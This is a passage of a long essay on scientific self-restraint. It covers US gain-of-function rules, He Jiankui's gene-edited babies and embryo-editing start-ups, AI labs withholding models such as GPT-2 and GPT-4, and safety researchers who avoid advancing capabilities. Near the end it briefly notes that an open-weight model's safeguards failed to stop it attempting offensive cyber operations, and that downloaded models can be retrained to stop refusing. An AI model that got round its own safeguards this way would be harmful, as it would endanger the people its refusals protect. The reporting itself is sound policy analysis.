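Officials also changed their minds about whether a good purpose should exempt research. The 2017 guidance exempted surveillance and vaccine production, two of the main justifications for this kind of research. In 2023 the advisory board recommended dropping the exemption because the danger of a pathogen does not depend on why someone made it. The 2024 policy dropped it, but left out the "No Blue Sky" principle, which Epstein considered the most important safeguard.

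The 2024 policy had little time to work. It was due to start in May 2025, but that month the NIH began carrying out an order from President Trump on dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it issued instructions for suspending or terminating such projects. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

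The seven outcomes it names are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2009 survey. The advisory board had listed those experiments as work that might deserve a closer look. The government will now refuse to fund them if they could have "significant negative societal consequences". The ban also covers mirror organisms, so American federal funders now have the kind of rule that Adamala and colleagues asked for. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent board must review it first.

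Much of the old discretion remains. The lead scientist still makes the first judgement and certifies it in writing, although the new board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The ban does not cover research that uses only private money, and extending it would take further regulation or legislation, but universities that receive federal life-science money must report any privately funded work of this kind. The ban also excludes most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents.

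Penalties are now much heavier. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, says the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objects. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness.

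Some evidence supports their worry about overreach. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In 2011 the rule was vague and carried no penalties, so researchers were free to decide that their work was an exception. When a vague rule can end a career, researchers have a reason to avoid any work it might prohibit, as many who studied sex and drugs did after the grants controversy of 2003.

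Guidance from each funding agency will determine how near is too near. CIDRAP reported that the government planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026, but the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue the guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued it and the review board exists.

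## Editing the genes of human embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy. The resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

Gene-editing scientists put their position in writing in 2015, three years before the first known breach, whereas microbiologists left their rule about dangerous pathogens unwritten until funders imposed conditions.

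### The agreement of 2015

Embryo editing became practical after 2012, when scientists turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

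The summit's closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, supported laboratory research on embryos but said nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. No proposed use had yet met those conditions. The committee added that the question "should be revisited on a regular basis", as quoted in Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*.

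This was a postponement, and its terms soon loosened. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, but admitted that these were "necessarily vague" because societies, caregivers and patients would read them differently. The committee also preferred national regulation and voluntary self-regulation to an international ban. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes the report and how one reader interpreted it.

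### He Jiankui's experiment

Early in 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he asked a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee to approve an experiment that would do so.

He Jiankui enrolled eight couples in which the husband had HIV. Standard sperm washing already prevented the father from infecting the child, so the editing treated no illness. It was meant to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, so that the child would be much less likely to catch the virus later in life.

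News of the project broke on 26 November 2018, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. A reporter had found it in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui then let the Associated Press report that twin girls born from edited embryos were already a month old. Two days later he told the summit that another woman was pregnant, and that one twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, which would not protect her from HIV.

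### Sixty people who knew

People outside the study had known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, although commentators called him a rogue. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty of them, and several had objected in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatric oncologist who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling He why the plan was wrong, and came away "assuming that I had dissuaded him". William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, stayed in touch with He, hoping to slow him down, but neither Porteus nor Hurlbut knew that the trial had already begun.

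Others knew about the pregnancy. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, had advised against the experiment and then urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory steps. When Quake learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company, answered that the experiment risked the child's health and that he would rather not be "kept in the loop". Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello remained an adviser to the company.

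Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies*, writes that scientists who spoke about these conversations recalled feeling uneasy and defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. That defence is fair for Porteus and Hurlbut, but not for anyone who knew about the pregnancy.

It was also unclear whom they should have told. An American with doubts could have approached a Chinese university, a hospital whose ethics committee had apparently signed the application, a ministry in Beijing or the press. Science News reported that the ministry suspended the work within days of the announcement, so it might have been the best choice. But the Harvard geneticist George Church doubts that the experiment surprised the Chinese government. If he is right, a report would have changed little.

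In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed an international system for reporting such experiments. Even without the power to punish anyone, a body that received these reports could have put the separate private objections together and noticed that He Jiankui was ignoring them all. Without such a body, his critics could do little but argue with him, and their disapproval had no consequences for him until the news broke.

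### "I complied with all the criteria"

He Jiankui seemed surprised by the outrage, Cohen reports in *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* (2018). At dinner that evening, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had worked on the 2017 report, asked him whether he understood the principles in that report and in a similar British one. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he said.

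Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, thinks scientific leaders contributed to the affair by failing to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, another author of the report, replies that He Jiankui ignored its strict criteria. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped him. Hynes and Charo are probably right about He Jiankui himself, who spoke at scientific meetings without mentioning the trial, presumably because he knew how the audience would react. Chinese investigators also accused him, in preliminary findings, of forging documents and evading supervision, but they published no proof.

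A clearer rule could have made more difference to the people around He Jiankui than to him. Quake's advice to get the proper approvals made sense only if approval could make the experiment acceptable. Under a rule against ever starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, anyone who heard the plan would have known that it broke the rule, without assessing its medical value or its paperwork. The 2015 statement had come close to such a rule, and the 2017 report had made it less clear.

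The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), which closed the Hong Kong summit, recalled the 2015 position but did not restore it. The statement called the experiment irresponsible but declined to ask for a ban, and said it was time to set standards for future trials.

### What the punishment did

More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling He Jiankui's research "crazy". He lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China also changed its law. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, He Jiankui has since served his sentence and returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese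 government.

The people who had kept quiet mostly fared better. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut without publishing details of its review. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, who had sat in on a meeting where couples discussed consent. Williams writes in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Deem has left Rice and denies a report that he regularly received data from the trial.

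He Jiankui's is the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. No second case has come to light in the eight years since, although a visible breach can lead others to follow, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years in the field, told Ashley Smart for Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that he had seen no sign until 2025 that anyone wanted to take embryo editing to the clinic.

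The norm lasted even though countries had never agreed on a common rule. By 2018, the United States and most of Europe had effectively banned the practice, while Chinese guidelines prohibited only embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment*, 2018). According to Fortune (2025), 70 countries outlaw embryo editing or block it through funding restrictions, which leaves many that do neither.

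Law and fear of prison explain some of this restraint, and the faults of CRISPR, the editing technique, explain more. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. CRISPR can also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors might not detect this because they can safely remove only a few cells to test before a pregnancy.

There was little medical demand for editing embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Researchers who examined 19 single-gene disorders in 2019 estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. The norm held, but for most of that time few people had much reason to break it. A clinic that broke it secretly would also be missing from the count of known cases.

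### Ten years instead of "for now"

Calls for a moratorium grew in 2019, after the Hong Kong summit declined to recommend one. But many scientists were already discussing how to proceed. In 2020 Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* objected that the old consensus had collapsed and that scientists and bioethicists were now mostly drawing up a roadmap. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said neither the evidence on safety nor the public debate was complete.

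In May 2025 three organizations representing much of the gene-therapy field, including companies, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) called such editing far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. One of the Alliance's partners, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), also cited how few patients might benefit and the rapid progress of other treatments.

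A fixed term removes some of the vagueness that He Jiankui exploited, because nobody can claim to have met the criteria early. But BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement, which is meant to guide national legislatures, has no legal force. The three bodies repeated the statement that November in response to reports of commercial plans, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026.

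### The companies and their case

In 2025, reporters identified three American start-ups that hoped to edit embryos. The best funded is Preventive, a San Francisco company that the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington founded with $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

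In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long said Preventive was looking at working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Long also said executives had privately claimed they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research showed the technique was safe.

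The other two, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. The new company promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethics review, and on severe inherited diseases.

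Harrington thinks it is better to edit genes in an embryo than in an adult. In a statement quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, he argues that editing an adult's genes is difficult and usually cannot undo damage that a disease has already done, while an embryo has only a few cells to correct. Editing an embryo could also spare the child's descendants the disease. He has suggested that it could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle, whereas gene therapies for patients often cost millions.

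Embryo testing can't help some couples because every embryo they conceive would inherit the disease. Such couples are rare in the United States, but a 2020 report by the American and British academies suggested that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands at risk of passing on sickle cell disease. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start by editing embryos for these couples. If editing proved safe, she would also consider it for women who produce few embryos and might otherwise need many rounds of IVF.

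Preventive can also say that it is doing what the scientific bodies asked for. The 2015 statement called for intensive laboratory research, and Preventive says it will do that research and publish the results. If it has kept to this plan, it has broken no agreement.

Critics doubt that preventing disease is the real aim of companies that want to edit embryos. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, said that such companies are "either lying, delusional, or both" and really want "baby improvement", according to Business Standard (2025). Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued openly for enhancement at a meeting in Berkeley in 2025. He said that editing embryos against disease had no real benefit, because testing already worked for nearly everyone, and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby".

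### When the money comes from elsewhere

Universities can dismiss a scientist, funders can withdraw grants and journals can refuse papers. These sanctions worked on He Jiankui because he was a professor who wanted scientific recognition and planned to publish. A company with private investors and paying patients can operate without universities, research funders or journals. The NIH regulated recombinant DNA research by attaching conditions to its grants, but American authorities can't do the same for embryo editing because the federal government already refuses to fund research on human embryos.

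Researchers can also get round national law by going abroad. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, went to Mexico to create the first "three-parent baby", reported in 2016, because American rules did not allow the procedure. In 2017 He Jiankui asked a consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand. Berry said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three bodies behind the moratorium think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

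The companies still depend on the scientific community for respected advisers, who often have university posts and reputations to protect. Preventive's advisers include Amato, who works at Oregon Health & Science University, and a co-inventor of prime editing, a more precise form of CRISPR. The Broad Institute, which licenses prime editing and a related method called base editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. The institute could enforce those licences in court, although that may be harder against a clinic overseas.

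Professional disapproval of embryo editing may also be weaker than it looks. A Boston reporter, in an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, described hearing from scientists who secretly want a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so publicly. If there are many of them, some of the apparent consensus is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide a view because they wrongly believe few others share it. A company that argues its case openly could lead these scientists to speak up.

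Academic and commercial work already overlap. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported using base editing in human embryos without the chromosomal damage that earlier methods caused. Brown (2026), in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, notes that one co-author works for Nucleus Genomics, a DNA-testing start-up. The 2015 statement allowed this kind of laboratory research, but the result weakened one of the practical reasons for waiting. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, responded with a new call for a temporary moratorium. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* warned that news coverage of the work made embryo editing seem safer and more inevitable than the evidence supported.

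In the United States, the main legal barrier is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has attached to federal spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the passage before the company closed, and Tie now points to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Congress could remove the barrier by leaving the passage out of the next bill.

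## What AI laboratories choose not to publish or release

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its newest language model, for almost nine months because it feared misuse, although no law prevented the release. The decision set off a debate among AI researchers about when to keep results to themselves. Within a few years the leading companies were withholding much more, and outsiders found it hard to tell whether they were being cautious or protecting trade secrets.

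### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, which was remarkable at the time. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

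OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also conceded that nobody could control such research without slowing AI progress as a whole, because the same techniques were central to other AI research.

In May OpenAI began calling its approach a staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, starting with smaller or weaker versions, while watching for misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text each version produced. The table gives the versions' sizes in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

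| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small difference between the last two scores made the company more willing to release the full model. OpenAI released it on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

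By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Some teams followed OpenAI's example and withheld the larger versions of their own models. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

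Two master's students at Brown University did publish a replica. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, which would make withholding the model futile. Bostrom and colleagues recommend talking before acting, and this worked with Leahy, but the students' release was enough to undo everyone else's restraint. OpenAI also found such conversations difficult, because they touched on proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations.

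Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. People in AI policy welcomed the decision as an early attempt at a norm, even if this model was not especially risky. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not the decision was right. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides, including *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision as the only sustainable path for AI research.

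OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, although one of its partner institutes had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that the company's monitoring was reliable, since it mostly covered public online communities and would have missed private plans. Even a complete absence of misuse would not have settled whether OpenAI's caution was necessary, because either the model was harmless or the caution had worked.

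*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that some experts still recommended staged release. This approach works only while the developer controls the model. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted access began.

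### Attempts to agree on a norm

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to turn such one-off decisions into common practice. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should state in their papers the purpose of the work, the computing power it used and its possible consequences, and should routinely discuss those consequences with colleagues. Research leaders should review risks early in a project and commend staff who point them out. Conferences should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should have a separate panel with wider expertise decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

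Without the separate panel, authors who admitted a serious risk might lose a publication for their honesty. But the Partnership had no agreed list of risky research to give such a panel, and some of the researchers it consulted thought considering consequences was not part of their job at all.

NeurIPS, one of the field's two leading conferences, had already tried something similar. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. The next year it introduced a checklist that included social impact and reproducibility. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported the statements, but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote them only after finishing the work. The conference's requirements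 also applied only to papers submitted to it.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers what the norm should be. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at the two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The survey ran in September and October 2019, just before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

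Among respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. The survey defined this as a discussion of at least an hour that includes the lead and senior authors and can lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. While 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said that they must always share the trained model. Views in industry and academia did not differ significantly.

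OpenAI had similarly published a paper on its methods and withheld the trained model. This approach follows the scientific custom of sharing findings, but it offers little protection against anyone with the skill and money to rebuild the model from the paper.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Researchers who published models like GPT-2 often borrowed an argument from computer security. People who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker, allow time for a fix and then publish, on the theory that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the theory also holds for AI.

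Publishing a result most helps attackers who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. It makes little difference to other attackers. Who benefits also depends on what a laboratory publishes. An original insight helps highly skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train their own.

Defenders benefit from publication only if they learn something new, a good defence exists, and they can spread it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws meet these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Locks meet the conditions less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using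 master keys.

Much misuse of AI is hard to patch, as with the locks, because it exploits the ways people normally deal with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software might help, but it could mean monitoring calls and flagging genuine ones by mistake. Attackers can also run their output through a published detector and keep only what it misses.

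Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not count the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy. The effect of publication also depends on the type of misuse. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, defenders can also use it to find and patch them.

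### If one laboratory holds back, will another publish?

OpenAI's critics argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because someone else would publish a similar model. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this consideration and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise every group that could replicate a model might publish it because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

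Hagendorff takes the term "forbidden knowledge" from Kempner and colleagues and applies it to machine-learning results that are dangerous because of how people could use them. In one earlier case, the researchers behind Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only an outline of its code to protect online poker. In another, the developers of DeepNude, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it shortly after release, but people could still use it on other websites.

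Hagendorff gives two replies to the claim that someone else will do the work. One is that moral behaviour is contagious, so a researcher who abstains may lead others to abstain. The other is that major innovations are not inevitable, and one can say only that others will make them "with a certain likelihood".

The evidence that good behaviour spreads by example comes partly from studies of household solar panels and sustainable diets, where behaving well doesn't give a rival an advantage. An example also works only if other laboratories can see it. One laboratory's restraint does make publication less likely, but when many groups could publish, the likelihood that at least one does can still be very high.

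Hagendorff would mostly limit the sharing of research rather than the research itself, because most machine-learning methods have countless uses and only a few narrow applications are clearly harmful. But strict limits on sharing might drive work underground. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned of a "black market" in which rejected research circulates without mainstream criticism, though it thought this unlikely because researchers need respectable publications to advance their careers. That is a good argument about university scientists, but a company can pay its researchers well for work it never publishes.

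### From openness to commercial secrecy

AI laboratories did stop publishing much of their research over the next few years, mainly because it had become valuable. At its founding in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. Its GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. It had described its methods when it withheld GPT-2, but with GPT-4 it withheld most of the methods as well as the model, although the researchers surveyed in 2019 thought that scientists should almost always share their methods in detail.

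Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that everyone would soon find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports a financial explanation from other observers, who noted that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful and that it could let their creators keep more of the value.

Other laboratories became more guarded too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The remaining industry papers had become better documented, possibly because companies were publishing code and data that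 no longer gave them a competitive edge.

These figures are only indirect evidence of secrecy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found a decline in industry-funded conference papers after 2020, but it suggests that companies were turning to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing. Companies still publish a lot. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Google and Microsoft have each produced more papers than any university on foundation models, the large models used as a base for many applications.

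### Why a withheld paper is weak evidence

A company may withhold a paper because it fears misuse or because it fears competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious company would withhold a certain result 90% of the time and a purely commercial one 80% of the time. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either type, learning that it withheld the result should raise the observer's estimate that it is cautious from 50% to only 53%.

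The Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that it is hard to distinguish real concern about consequences from the protection of valuable technology. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) argued that publication decisions should follow established procedures, partly so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. No such procedure governs the leading companies' decisions about their own papers.

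Withholding a paper also does not stop the work. Like the American physicists who kept fission results out of print in 1940, a company's researchers can keep using what they have found. They lose some public recognition, while the company gains a lead over its rivals. Refusing to do the work is a much stronger restraint. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. These are only stated intentions, but anyone who did resign would deprive the project of their skills.

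A company that withholds a finished model may lose customers, a risk Anthropic took when it held back an early chatbot in 2022 and when it paused general releases in 2026. Withholding a model is therefore better evidence of caution than the absence of a paper. The company can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one.

Secrecy probably slows competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Secrecy accounts for only part of the gap, since differences in chips and money also contribute to it.

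Withholding work to gain that time also makes it harder for outsiders to see what laboratories are working on, and Shevlane and Dafoe consider this visibility necessary for holding laboratories to account. Rivals see less too, so a laboratory has little basis for believing that its competitors are also holding back, as a norm requires.

### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

A company can also make the model itself less capable of harm. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor scored 33%.

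Moonshot gave up some performance that customers might have paid for, which withholding a paper does not require. The approach also suits open-weight models like this one, whose weights became public in November. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, and they can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Refusals had also not worked well in the earlier Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

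The sacrifice was modest, however. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good commercial reasons to improve. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in. Some of the lost ability would also have helped defenders find flaws to patch. Still, outsiders can check this kind of restraint, unlike a decision to withhold a paper, by testing how well the released model hacks.

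## AI safety researchers who avoid advancing capabilities

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared particular kinds of misuse. Many people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe follow a broader norm of avoiding anything that speeds up AI progress. They reason that if nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, each advance in capability research leaves less time to find out.

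The norm is unwritten, and people enforce it by criticising one another. In *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, DaemonicSigil (2023) described it on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Members kept quiet about ideas that might advance capabilities, and rebuked peers who shared such ideas or suggested they might do so. Researchers who proposed certain projects were warned that the results could be too risky. Some members would not even mention a published paper they considered a big advance, to avoid drawing attention to it.

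### Joseph Redmon leaves computer vision

Joseph Redmon, a well-known AI researcher, stopped for different reasons. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a 2016 program that finds and labels objects in images in real time. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had quit computer-vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*.

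Redmon was joining an argument about the new impact statements at NeurIPS. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had asked for an example of someone who should withhold a paper because of its broader impact. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that Redmon offered himself as one. Grosse thought specialists should predict social effects, which Redmon called "a really bad argument". A Stanford student suggested that Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness instead of leaving, and others suggested that he work only in a field such as medical imaging.

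The project lost Redmon's skills when he left, but the work he objected to continued. Two months later, three other developers released YOLOv4 through the project's official account. According to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020), it was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version.

Redmon has since returned to machine learning, and now describes himself as a research scientist working on machine learning for the environment. He co-wrote *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that analyses observations of the Earth for non-profit groups. This is close to what some colleagues had suggested in 2020, since he avoids the uses he objects to without giving up the field.

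### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, was studying the dangers of advanced AI long before the current frontier companies existed. In November 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explained that results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the default under Merton's norm of common ownership, which holds that a scientist needs a reason to withhold a result.

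MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a task. Soares, its executive director, used two mathematical comparisons to explain why success might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that can. An insight of this kind could help people build dangerous systems sooner.

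Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, because its consequences might take five or ten years to emerge, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

He also wanted to stop researchers from censoring their own thoughts. MIRI's staff had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not worked out, and those ideas might include the ones they most needed. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its danger only if someone wanted to publish it. The only evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions.

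Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, though he thought outsiders would lose little for the time being because few of them used the institute's early work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would show others the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). But outsiders could learn little from it, because they cannot judge whether results they have never seen were dangerous or valuable. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top focus.

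### Safety work that also makes better products

A researcher who wants to avoid advancing capabilities has to know which work advances them. The standard disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers they prefer. RLHF can make a model more honest and less harmful, but it also makes the model more useful and therefore easier to sell, which helps pay for more capable models.

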